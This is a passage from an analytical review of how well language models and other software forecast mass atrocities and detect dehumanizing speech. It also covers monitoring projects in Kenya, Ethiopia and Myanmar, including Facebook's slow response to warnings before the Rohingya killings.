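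The language models' overall scores fell when Nemkova gave them the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. The comparison with the regression was still unequal, because the regression had more recent figures and data on deaths. But a model that does worse with relevant evidence than without it is a poor choice for an early warning system. The regression did not do well either, since at least two thirds of its alarms were false in every group of countries.

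The coverage gap is a problem for all text-based methods. Myanmar, which has the least news per event, is also first in the Early Warning Project's latest ranking. A system trained mainly on English-language news would have the least data on some of the countries where a warning matters most. Collecting local speech could help fill that gap, if the software works in the languages spoken there.

### Newer models and leaked outcomes

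Nemkova tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, but not newer models that reason at length or search for news. Such models are difficult to test on past events because their training data may include the outcomes, a problem researchers call leakage. Mueller and colleagues could avoid this by refitting their small model on earlier data for every month of the test, but retraining a frontier model a hundred times would be too expensive. Instructing the model to ignore the outcome isn't a reliable solution, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). A search tool can also leak outcomes by returning articles published after the forecast date.

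Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by studying the war that began with the strikes on Iran in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave current frontier models only the news available at each one. The models answered 42 questions whose answers researchers could later check. At several early moments, some models predicted escalation before the fighting started. Their reasoning went beyond political rhetoric to military commitments, deterrence and supplies. At first they also tended to predict that the war would soon be contained, but they stopped doing so as it spread.

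This is better evidence of skill than a test on old wars, but Li and colleagues say they did not design it as a forecasting benchmark. They chose the moments in hindsight, as turning points in a war that did break out. The study includes no crises that ended without war, so it can't show how often the models would have given a false alarm. The models were also less reliable on political signals among many actors than on economics and logistics. Early warning from speech depends on reading political signals, because an analyst has to judge whether a minister's or militia leader's threat is a bluff or preparation for violence.

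Live tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. In the autumn of 2025, the forecasting platform Metaculus held one for AI systems, with questions on geopolitics, health, science and other subjects. After surveying 39 of the systems' developers, Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses frontier models, choices about the software around the model make a much larger difference. A poor score may therefore reflect a badly built system more than the limits of its model. Mass atrocities are so rare that a similar tournament on them would need questions about related events, such as whether a particular militia will attack civilians next month.

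### Battle or attack on civilians?

Language models could also help produce the event data that forecasts depend on, by sorting reports of violence into types. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested how well models sorted 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, including battles, riots and violence against civilians. Four small general-purpose models agreed with the human coding for 62 to 79 per cent of events. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict reports reached 94 to 97 per cent.

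The general models made systematic mistakes. Gemma, one of the four, labelled up to 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake, so its output would exaggerate the number of attacks on civilians and could set off false alarms. When the researchers added phrases that made an armed group sound less legitimate, the general models changed as many as two thirds of their labels for Cameroon and a third for Nigeria. A government or rebel group could exploit this by choosing how to describe its enemies in press releases.

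Such phrases had little effect on the specially trained models, but these models still labelled governments and rebels differently. Muki and Owolabi report that in Nigeria, state forces received the more legitimate label 36.5 per cent more often than other armed groups did in the same tactical circumstances. The researchers chose small models to save time and money, so larger ones may do better.

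This kind of bias would be especially harmful in atrocity forecasting because the state is often the killer. If a program records soldiers' killing of villagers as a battle, it leaves those deaths out of the count of civilian victims. A correct warning would then look like a false alarm, and a model trained on the same records would learn to ignore the signs that preceded the killing.

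## How well software detects dehumanizing language

Warnings based on speech need a reliable count of dehumanizing posts, and there are too many posts for a team to count by hand. Researchers have tried to automate the count with word lists, word vectors, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and language models that follow written instructions. Language models are the most accurate, but most tests have used English text in which dehumanizing passages were far more common than in ordinary conversation.

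### Word lists

The simplest program searches for terms such as "vermin" and "cockroach", using a list that researchers write themselves or take from a database such as Hatebase. It is cheap to run and easy to check, but it treats an advert for pest control much like a threat.

Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, tested a slightly better version, a program that combined a word list with a score for how unpleasant a passage's words were. The list had names of animals, terms of moral disgust, and names of ethnic, religious and sexual groups. The researchers collected 918 English passages from political forums and film subtitles, each containing at least one listed word, and two people judged whether each passage dehumanized anyone. The program caught 75% of the dehumanizing passages (its recall), but only 24% of the passages it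 flagged were dehumanizing (its precision). Its recall would probably be lower in everyday use, because the test excluded passages with none of the listed words.

### Word vectors

Word vectors are the word embeddings that Kennedy and colleagues used on Nazi propaganda. Each is a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near a given word. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, used vectors to study how the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. For one measure, they averaged the vectors for "vermin", "rats", "cockroaches", "fleas" and similar words, then calculated how close words such as "gay" and "homosexual" were to the result. They measured closeness with cosine similarity:

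similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Real vectors usually have a hundred or more numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the vermin vector is (3, 4) and a group's vector is (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If the group's vector moves to (5, 0) the next year, the similarity falls to 15 / 25, or 0.60, because writers now use the group's name less like the names of pests.

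By this measure, "gay" became less associated with vermin over the 30 years. "Homosexual" was more strongly associated with vermin throughout, with no significant change. But the measure describes a whole year of newspapers and doesn't identify which articles produced the association. No *Times* writer directly compared LGBTQ people to vermin, and the only three paragraphs that explicitly mentioned the comparison criticized it.

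Another of the team's measures is how pleasant the words closest to a group's name are. The score was unusually low in 1999, after the newspaper's coverage of the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student, had used many words about violence. Sympathetic coverage of victims can therefore look like hostility towards them, and a forecaster using this measure might see it worsen after an attack instead of before one.

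### Classifiers trained on examples

To fine-tune a language model, researchers take one already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier can use the whole sentence, not just single words. Engelmann and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT, a small language model trained on hateful text, on 90 per cent of their labelled passages. They compared the result with three versions of HateBERT trained to detect related kinds of abuse.

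| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word list and unpleasantness score | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| HateBERT trained on offensive language | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| HateBERT trained on abusive language | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HateBERT trained on hate speech | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| HateBERT trained on dehumanizing language | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The version trained on dehumanizing language had the highest precision but missed 45 per cent of the dehumanizing passages. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers kept all the training passages out of the test. If they didn't, the classifier would do worse on new text than it did in the test.

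Some of the classifier's correct answers would also be useless for early warning, because Engelmann and colleagues counted insults to individuals as well as to groups. For example, the classifier correctly flagged a passage that compares ending a relationship to pulling off a leech.

### Language models that follow a prompt

Researchers can describe the task to a large language model in a prompt instead of training it on labelled examples. In *Beyond Hate Speech*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They took 906 dehumanizing posts from an existing English dataset. For the easier test, they added 906 posts that were not dehumanizing, a little under half of which were hateful. For the harder test, all 906 added posts were hateful but not dehumanizing. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on both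 tests.

| Method | Best accuracy, easier test | Best accuracy, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 72.7% | 68.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 67.4% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Similarity to a vermin vector | 53.5% | 55.1% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Claude's accuracy on the harder test was 54 per cent with no examples. It was 78 per cent with five examples and 71 per cent with a different five, when the researchers counted only the cases that Claude called blatant. A monitoring team that changed its prompt mid-year could therefore create a false trend in its data. GPT-4.1 mini did no better than guessing in these tests. When Saffari and colleagues asked it to choose among six labels, including threats and derogation (openly insulting a group), it had 89 per cent precision and 55 per cent recall. The format of the question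 may have caused much of its earlier failure.

A test in which half the posts are dehumanizing also makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Judging by its scores on the easier test, Claude caught about 93 per cent of the dehumanizing posts and wrongly flagged about 24 per cent of the others. At those rates, if only one post in a hundred were dehumanizing, precision would be about 4 per cent. Real precision should be higher, because the dataset consists of posts chosen to be difficult for classifiers and contains far more hate than ordinary conversation.

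On the harder test, Claude wrongly labelled 43 per cent of the derogatory posts as dehumanizing. It made the same mistake with 17 of the 36 threats, but this would do little harm in early warning because monitors would want to see threats anyway. It sometimes missed implied comparisons, such as a joke about whether a dog was smarter than members of a certain group. The models caught that joke only when the prompt asked them to explain their answers.

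### Uneven errors across groups

Claude's scores were fairly similar across the ten groups that appeared most often, though slightly lower for women and trans people. The other three models did much worse on posts about women, Muslims and trans people. Mistral often missed dehumanizing posts about refugees and South Asians, while Claude more often missed those about immigrants and lesbians. False alarms were more common than misses for most groups. Mistral was especially likely to flag posts about gay men, Chinese people and trans people that were hateful but not dehumanizing.

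Some of these results come from few posts (the harder test had 68 about refugees and 45 about South Asians), so the exact ranking of groups is uncertain. But uneven errors are a serious problem for anyone comparing the danger to two minorities, because if the software misses twice as many posts about one of them, that minority will seem safer than it is.

### A test of models from 2026

Models have improved since that study. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models available in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The test covered hate speech in general, using 3,728 short English sentences. Each model's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences it caught and the share of harmless ones it let through, was 95 to 97 per cent. The models might do less well on dehumanization, which is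 harder to define, or on real posts, which are messier than test sentences.

Even these models' error rates differed by group. The sentences came from HateCheck, a published test set that includes 421 sentence patterns, each repeated for seven groups. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

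Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic to the prompt did not close the gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about immigrants with the definition than without it. A monitoring team would therefore need to name every threatened group in its prompt, including groups that legal definitions of hate speech often omit, such as members of an opposition party.

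Sending people only the cases that the software is unsure about could also save time, but this would work better with some models than others. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 per cent of its wrong answers, so a human reviewer would not have seen most of its mistakes.

### Amharic and the Tigray war

English results may not hold in the languages of high-risk countries, which often have much less labelled text. Ethiopia is one of the better studied cases. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech*, Ayele, Jalew and colleagues (2024) had native Amharic speakers label 8,258 tweets from a 15-month period as hateful, offensive or normal. The best of seven fine-tuned models was one already adapted to African languages. It had an F1 score of 0.75 for this task and 0.71 for identifying the type of target, such as an ethnic or political group.

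Those scores are good enough to help people find tweets to read, but they don't show how well the model would work on an ordinary day's tweets. The researchers selected tweets partly with a list of hateful and offensive terms and partly from periods of controversy, so half of the sample was hateful. Selection like this is hard to avoid. For the earlier *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches* (2023), Ayele, Yimam and colleagues labelled 15,100 tweets out of more than 18 million. If they had chosen them purely at random, they might have found few hateful ones.

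Word vectors can help researchers find terms they don't already know. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) describes a search of 4.1 million YouTube comments. The researchers started with 61 words, including ordinary ones such as the names of parties and ethnic groups, and added words with similar vectors in three rounds. This method finds spelling variants and related insults, but it can miss an insult that uses none of these words.

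*The Rhetoric of Atrocity*, a 2026 dissertation on the Tigray war, uses ten categories of speech from Gregory Gordon's work on atrocity speech law. Rewina Sahle Bedemariam collected tweets containing ethnic slurs and words related to the conflict, then fine-tuned HateBERT to sort them into these categories. Raters from the Tigrayan diaspora reported how much anger, fear and disgust some of the tweets caused, how threatening and violent the tweets seemed, and how they wanted to respond.

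Bedemariam argues that the model's output agrees with the ratings well enough to support the categories. The ratings are a useful check on whether the categories matter to the people under attack, but they don't measure how many tweets the classifier got wrong or whether any category became more common before massacres. HateBERT is an English model, so it is poorly suited to posts in Amharic or Tigrinya. Bedemariam calls for tools that cover more languages and use more context.

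### Coded terms, irony and quotation

People change their vocabulary to avoid moderation. In 2016, some users replaced ethnic slurs with the names of companies and sweets, using "Google" to mean Black people and "Skittle" to mean Muslims. A classifier trained before such a change may miss the new terms just as they start to spread. In Digital Hate Review (September 2026), Patrick Wu and colleagues propose a tool that searches for new terms and passes them to people to evaluate, which could help monitors keep their software up to date.

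Recognizing even an obvious insult can require local knowledge. Engelmann and colleagues found a post that called California's governor, Gavin Newsom, "Newslime". A reader who didn't know the governor's name could take "Newslime" for a surname.

Irony is harder to detect because it may contain no unusual words. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 304 comments on two newspaper websites that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one comment was explicit. The rest used irony, analogies, coded language or visual cues. CIR's *Normalised and Invisible* (2024) found that women and girls in Ethiopia received more irony and mockery, and less openly aggressive hate speech, than ethnic or religious groups did. Software that recognizes only aggressive speech would therefore undercount abuse of women and girls.

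Software also makes the opposite error, flagging sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 such sentences, or about 16 per cent. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the quotation, but it still labelled the sentence hateful. Engelmann and colleagues told their annotators not to count passages that retell someone else's abuse. That rule suits a count of hostile speakers, but a radio presenter can spread a leader's words by quoting them with approval, so monitors need to know whether the person quoting agrees.

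### Pictures and sound

Most of these tests used only text, but a meme's insult may be entirely in the picture, as when a harmless caption accompanies a picture of rats. Ayele and colleagues mention two Amharic projects that went further, one using text taken from Facebook memes and the other using features of audio recordings, but the meme project still left out the pictures. Current language models can often process pictures directly, but they still need to recognize the person or group shown.

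Radio adds another source of error, because software usually has to turn the broadcast into text before classifying it. If a transcription program gets 80 per cent of slurs right and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those, the two together will catch only 72 per cent of the slurs broadcast. Slang and local names for groups are probably among the words that transcription software most often gets wrong.

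### When people disagree

Software can't match human judgement closely if people don't agree with one another. Engelmann's two annotators scored 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussing the first 600 passages barely improved their agreement on the rest. In the Amharic study, all five annotators chose the same label for only 39 per cent of the tweets. They disagreed even more about the targets, and were unanimous for only 14 per cent of the tweets that the majority classed as ethnic hatred. In Ethiopia, where many parties represent ethnic groups, an attack on a party can be both political and ethnic.

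Annotators sometimes disagree because they have different knowledge. For the research institute DAIR's study of the Tigray war, seven annotators spent four months reviewing posts from a collection of 5.5 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. One post, translated from Amharic, read "Clean the cockroaches". According to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, an annotator who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout did not recognize the context, but another, who lived abroad and had archived such posts during the war, quickly identified the post as genocidal. People who live through a war may therefore not know its propaganda, especially if they were cut off from the internet.

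Experienced moderators also disagree. *The Gray Area* (2026) analyzed 4.3 million entries in the records of Reddit's volunteer moderators and found that they disagreed on one case in seven. Many labelling projects settle disagreements by majority vote, so several people who lack the context can outvote the one who has it. A monitoring team would do better to keep every annotator's answer and ask local specialists to review the disputed posts.

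### A six-point scale of intensity

A yes-or-no label also either puts a mild stereotype in the same class as a call for murder or draws a sharp line between them. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Babak Bahador proposes scoring speech about a group from 1 to 6 instead.

| Level | What the speaker says about the group | What the speaker wants done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disagreement | Its ideas or beliefs are wrong | Change its members' minds |
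| 2. Negative actions | It has done something bad but not violent, such as stealing | Protest or vote against it |
| 3. Negative character | Its members are stupid, lazy or dishonest | – |
| 4. Dehumanizing and demonizing | Its members are rats, germs, monsters or a cancer | – |
| 5. Violence | It has attacked people or will do so | Assault its members |
| 6. Death | It has killed people or will do so | Kill its members |

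Bahador calls the first three levels "early warning" because hostile speech usually begins with claims about "them" that are milder than dehumanization. A monitor could therefore notice speech becoming harsher before it became dehumanizing. Level 4 includes what Neilsen calls toxification, and levels 5 and 6 include accusations that the other side is planning a massacre.

But the top of the scale mixes threats with reports of real violence. A Ukrainian who writes that Russian soldiers killed civilians would score 6, the same as someone calling for a massacre. The bottom of the scale includes much ordinary political speech. The essay also doesn't test whether a rise on the scale predicts violence, and Owen's finding that dehumanizing imagery appeared suddenly in Rwanda suggests that speech doesn't always move up one level at a time. Bahador warns that governments could use such monitoring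 to limit legitimate dissent.

Ayele and colleagues tried a simplified version on their Amharic tweets. Annotators rated how hateful each tweet was from 1 to 5. Based on the average ratings, the researchers classed 72 per cent of hateful tweets as early warning (below 3), 17 per cent as dehumanization (3 to just under 4) and 11 per cent as incitement to violence (4 or above). The best models' ratings correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings, on a scale that also included offensive and normal tweets.

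These percentages don't measure how many tweets are dehumanizing, because a tweet can be extremely hateful without denying anyone's humanity. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement between annotators. A tweet averages 2 if two annotators rate it 5 and three rate it 0 (normal), or if all five rate it 2 (mildly hateful). In the first case, the tweet may be a coded threat that only two annotators understood.

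### How errors distort a trend

For early warning, the change from one week to the next often matters more than the total, and a classifier's errors don't cancel out in that comparison. For example, if a country produces a million posts a week and 1 per cent are dehumanizing, software that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless posts will flag 9,000 dehumanizing posts and 19,800 harmless ones.

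| | Dehumanizing posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 10,000 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| True share doubles | 20,000 | 18,000 | 19,600 | 37,600 |
| True share doubles, but recall falls to 45% | 20,000 | 9,000 | 19,600 | 28,600 |
| True share stays at 1%, but 2.9% of harmless posts get flagged | 10,000 | 9,000 | 28,710 | 37,710 |

In the first week, fewer than a third of the flags are correct. When the true share of dehumanizing language doubles, flags rise by only 31 per cent, because the number of wrong flags hardly changes. An alert set for a rise of 50 per cent or more would miss the doubling.

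The last two rows are more worrying. If dehumanizing speech doubles but speakers switch to coded terms that halve the software's recall, the number of flags falls slightly. If people start quoting slurs to condemn them, and the software therefore flags 2.9 per cent of harmless posts instead of 2 per cent, flags rise by 31 per cent with no increase in dehumanizing speech. Both changes in language are likely during a crisis, when the team most needs the index to be right.

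If the error rates are known and stay the same, simple arithmetic can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

R is recall and F is the share of harmless posts that the software flags. In the first week, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1 per cent, which is correct. But the result is very sensitive to F. If the team put F at 1.5 per cent, it would estimate the true share at 1.6 per cent, and if it put F at 2.5 per cent, it would estimate 0.4 per cent.

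Checking a random sample of flags by hand each week is more reliable. If people read 500 flags, they should find that about 31 per cent are correct in the first week and about 48 per cent after the true share doubles. Multiplying those percentages by the total number of flags gives roughly 9,000 and 18,000 correct flags, which shows the doubling. The same check would also expose a false rise caused by people quoting dehumanizing language, if the readers understand the context.

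Checking only the posts that the software flags would not reveal a fall in recall, because the missed posts are among those it didn't flag. In the first week, 1,000 of the 971,200 unflagged posts are missed cases, so a reader would have to go through about 970 posts on average to find one. It would take less work to ask people in the country for new insults and coded terms every week, then test whether the software catches them.

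## Monitoring projects in the field

Charities, universities and UN agencies have monitored hateful speech in high-risk countries since at least 2012, mostly by having people read posts. Their experience covers getting a warning to someone who can act on it and persuading them to act, two steps that tests of software leave out. It gives much less evidence about accuracy, because none of these projects appears to have published a dated list of its warnings and what happened after each one.

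### Dangerous speech before a calm election in Kenya

After Kenya's presidential election of December 2007, ethnic violence killed more than 1,000 people and drove over half a million from their homes. The Umati project monitored what Kenyans wrote online around the next presidential election, on 4 March 2013. iHub, a technology centre in Nairobi, ran it with Ushahidi, an organization whose software collects reports from the public. According to iHub's interim report *Umati*, five people spent eight hours a day searching Facebook pages, tweets, blogs and newspaper comments in English, Swahili, Somali, the slang Sheng and the languages of the four largest ethnic groups.

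For each hateful statement, the monitor filled in a form based on Benesch's framework, recording who was speaking, what the statement encouraged people to do and where any harm would take place. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) explains how the team then sorted statements using two scores from 1 to 3, one for the speaker's influence and one for how inflammatory the words were. A call to kill, beat or evict people always scored 3 for its wording. Unlike most classifiers, which judge only the text, the team rated such a call "moderately dangerous" if the speaker had little influence and "extremely dangerous" otherwise.

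Benesch's *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya’s 2013 Elections* (2014) reports that the monitors collected 5,683 hateful statements in eight months. A quarter of these called for beating, killing or evicting people because of their group, far more than the team had expected. iHub later put the total number of hateful statements at over 7,000. Extremely dangerous statements rose from 197 in February to 321 in March, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya’s online hate speech ‘spiked’ before March elections*.

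Yet the vote was calm. Separatists killed at least 13 people on the coast the night before, but the violence did not spread. The losing candidate, Raila Odinga, alleged fraud, took the case to the Supreme Court and accepted its ruling. A forecast of mass violence based on Umati's counts would have been wrong, and iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable sign of coming violence.

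This evidence comes from only one election. Little of the online speech from 2007 survives, so nobody knows whether the 2013 level was high or low by Kenyan standards. Other things had also changed since 2007. The International Criminal Court was prosecuting three Kenyans over the earlier violence, journalists avoided inflammatory stories, and churches, companies and football stars campaigned for peace. Benesch, who advised Umati, thinks these appeals helped keep the country calm but that it is impossible to measure how much each effort contributed.

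Umati also led to some action. The team forwarded distress calls to Uchaguzi, a website for reporting election problems, which passed information to the police and other partners. When the monitors noticed in January 2013 that inflammatory speech was becoming more common and more extreme, Benesch and the team started a campaign called Nipe Ukweli ("Give me truth"), which encouraged people to challenge false rumours. The vote was less than ten weeks away, which was enough time to start a public campaign but would have been very little to organize a peacekeeping force.

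The work was hard on the monitors. iHub gave them free counselling and extra leave, but still had to replace or retrain people after three to five months. Their productivity fell, and they both raised false alarms and missed cases. Benesch recommended using software for a broad first search and people for the finer judgements.

### Hatebase and the Ethiopian lexicon

Hatebase collected hateful terms instead of individual posts. It started in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. Volunteers contributed terms in more than 90 languages. HateBrain, a language-processing program described in slides by The Sentinel Project (2019), used the database to analyze posts. The Sentinel Project used the data in Kenya, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Monitoring hate speech as a law enforcement tool* (Quinn,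 2019) described growing interest from police and peacekeeping organizations, which wanted to measure the potential for conflict before it became violent.

Hatebase closed in 2022. Its staff deleted the user data and shut down the service that let other programs retrieve terms, leaving the website as an archive. The closing notice names humanitarian organizations, university researchers and content moderators among the groups the project had helped, but does not list any warnings that resulted or how they turned out. Monitors can still look up older slurs there but need another source for new ones.

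PeaceTech Lab, an American organization, has used machine learning, workshops and interviews to make lexicons of hate speech for about a dozen places, according to Cooper Hewitt's *Hate Speech Lexicons*. Its Ethiopian partners were the Centre for the Advancement of Rights and Democracy (CARD) and the Destiny Ethiopia project. People in Ethiopia explained which words they found inflammatory and why. Such a lexicon can help a monitor or moderator recognize a threat, but it doesn't provide a warning by itself.

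A lexicon can quickly become outdated. The research for PeaceTech Lab's *Hateful Speech and Conflict in the Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2021) ran from March to September 2020. The Tigray war began that November, before the lexicon came out, so contributors could not describe how the war was changing the language. The lexicon calls itself a "snapshot" and cautions that the meanings of its terms may change.

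### Many monitors in Ethiopia

One of the few measurements of how common hate speech is in ordinary online conversation also comes from Ethiopia. Researchers from Oxford and Addis Ababa University took a representative sample of Ethiopians' Facebook statements from four months around the 2015 election and classed only 0.7 per cent as hate speech, according to the University of Oxford. The Early Warning Project dates the government's mass killing of Oromo civilians to the same year. Speech may have changed before the killing, but the overall level of hate speech would have given little reason for alarm.

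By 2021 CARD was producing regular reports on Ethiopian social media, and MultiFact Check's *Biweekly Report* (2025) is a more recent bulletin of this kind. The edition covering 16 to 30 November 2025 is dated 8 December, so a threat posted on the first day would have been 22 days old by then. Reports with that delay can track political trends, but they are far too slow for responding to a call to attack a particular village.

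UNESCO-supported monitoring, by contrast, produced a trend that looks precise but is hard to interpret. The October 2024 peak was mostly ethnic hatred. By mid-2025, gender-based hate had risen sharply and flagged disinformation had fallen. But a UNESCO official said in allAfrica's *Digital Hate Speech Fuels Real-World Tensions* that the fall might reflect a change in what the monitoring tools searched for. The article doesn't explain who judged the posts, who received the findings or whether anyone acted on them.

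The Ethiopian government does its own monitoring through its media regulator, whose third study covered more than 2,000 items from Facebook, Telegram, YouTube, X and TikTok (Zekarias, 2025, *EMA raises alarm over escalating hate speech, fake news on social media*). Because federal forces are fighting in the Amhara region, the regulator may be under pressure to examine the government's opponents more closely than its supporters. Governments can also use such monitoring against critics.

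In 2025, the research institute DAIR, which studied posts from the Tigray war, issued one of the more specific warnings. It argued that hate speech could help restart war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and called on the African Union and the United Nations to reduce the tension, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *AI research group warns social media hate speech risks reigniting Ethiopia-Eritrea war*. But a senior general in Tigray's interim government was already saying that war seemed inevitable, so a reader of the news could have reached the same conclusion without analyzing any posts.

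### Four years of warnings to Facebook

Myanmar is the clearest case of warnings that reached an organization able to respond. Facebook was the main source of online news for most people there and had about 10 million users by 2016. Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) asks American regulators to investigate the company, now called Meta, and lists warnings for every year from 2013 to 2017.

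| Date | Warning or event | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2013 | A local activist and a visiting journalist raise hate speech with executives | Another activist later says the executive who met the journalist showed little interest |
| March 2014 | Academic Matt Schissler describes dehumanizing posts and doctored photos to six employees | Translates its rules into Burmese and supports stickers with peaceful messages |
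| March 2015 | Schissler tells staff that Facebook could contribute to a genocide | Launches a Burmese version of its rules in September, though local groups complain that it isn't enforcing them |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a Myanmar technology organization, compares Facebook's possible role to that of radio in Rwanda | Continues meeting activists |
| January 2017 | Madden repeats the comparison and says that the systems for removing posts don't work | Sends a delegation to Myanmar in June |
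| June 2017 | Researcher Victoire Rio asks for a better way to report urgent cases | No effective change before the attacks |
| 25 August 2017 | A Rohingya armed group attacks security posts, and the army begins a campaign of killing against Rohingya civilians | – |
| 27 August 2018 | A UN fact-finding mission publishes its findings | Bans the army's commander-in-chief and other military accounts |

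Amnesty International wants regulators to punish Meta, and much of its evidence comes from interviews in 2022, after the outcome was known. But the witnesses describe specific meetings, and some of their accounts agree with earlier reporting. The company also had only one Burmese-speaking moderator to check posts for Myanmar in mid-2014, based in Dublin.

The UN mission concluded that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that its response had been slow and ineffective. According to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), the mission's own investigators reported a post that called a human rights defender a Muslim traitor and drew comments such as "find him and kill him". After each of four reports, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed the post several weeks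 later, after the investigators reached a contact inside the company, but months afterwards they found at least 16 copies still online.

On the day the mission published its findings, Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to act", as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) reported. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the pages and accounts Facebook banned, including the army's television network, had almost 12 million followers. The bans came a year after the worst violence began and more than three years after Schissler had told staff that genocide was possible.

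### How good were the Myanmar warnings?

The Early Warning Project dates the start of the mass killing of Rohingya to 2016. Evaluators would count Schissler's and Madden's 2015 warnings as false alarms if they required the killing to begin within one year, but as correct if they allowed three. The 2017 warnings came after the killing had begun, so they would count as forecasts of escalation rather than onset, though they were still valuable because the worst killing had not yet happened.

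An automatic alert for a sudden rise in activity would probably have come after the activists recognized the danger. The analyst Raymond Serrato examined about 15,000 posts by supporters of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement. In one anti-Rohingya group with 55,000 members, interactions rose by 200 per cent around 24 and 25 August 2017, as the army's campaign was starting. The activists had seen the danger years earlier from the content of posts and their knowledge of the country, but they couldn't say when the killing would start.

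Other posts could have given a few weeks' notice. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages from July to December 2017, including the 55 days before the attacks of 25 August. The UN investigators found thousands of hateful posts over the full period, many of which portrayed the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to other ethnic groups. Shared administrators and internet addresses showed that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the army. Facebook removed 37 of the pages for hiding who was behind them, but not until August 2018.

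An outsider who counted hateful posts in July 2017 could have mistaken the army's campaign for the views of dozens of unrelated pages. That mistake would be serious if, as Owen found, speech by leaders and military commanders is a better guide to violence than speech by the public. Only Facebook had the internet address data, so it was in the best position to give a specific warning.

It isn't clear how many lives faster removals would have saved, since soldiers under orders did not need Facebook to kill. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, according to Silicon Republic. Amnesty International thinks that even good moderation would probably not have been enough while the company's ranking system kept promoting inflammatory posts.

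Some responses can also make things worse. Stickers introduced on Facebook in 2014 were meant to let users answer hateful posts peacefully. But according to an account quoted in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Facebook's software treated each sticker as a sign that people liked the post, and showed the post to more users. Monitoring teams should therefore test their planned responses as well as their alerts.

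Messages in Myanmar could be dangerous without dehumanizing anyone. In September 2017, one chain message urged Buddhists to prepare for an attack by Muslims, and another urged Muslims to prepare for an attack by Buddhists. Mobs then reportedly attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Schissler (2024) argues that researchers have focused too much on how posts portrayed the Rohingya. Nationalists also publicly threatened moderate Buddhists on Facebook, which helped silence people who might have objected.

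### Reporting hate in Myanmar today

Human Rights Myanmar tested whether Facebook had become more responsive. From August 2025 to July 2026, its staff found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that they judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. They watched the 232 Facebook posts for a month without reporting them, and in that time either Facebook or the users who wrote them removed 132. The staff then reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts. Facebook accepted three of the reports, rejected 89 and did not answer eight. After appeals, more than a third of the 232 posts were still online.

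Many rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have rejected some reports automatically when a deadline passed, though batch processing could also explain the pattern. Either way, a monitoring group relying on the ordinary reporting form would usually have waited days for a refusal.

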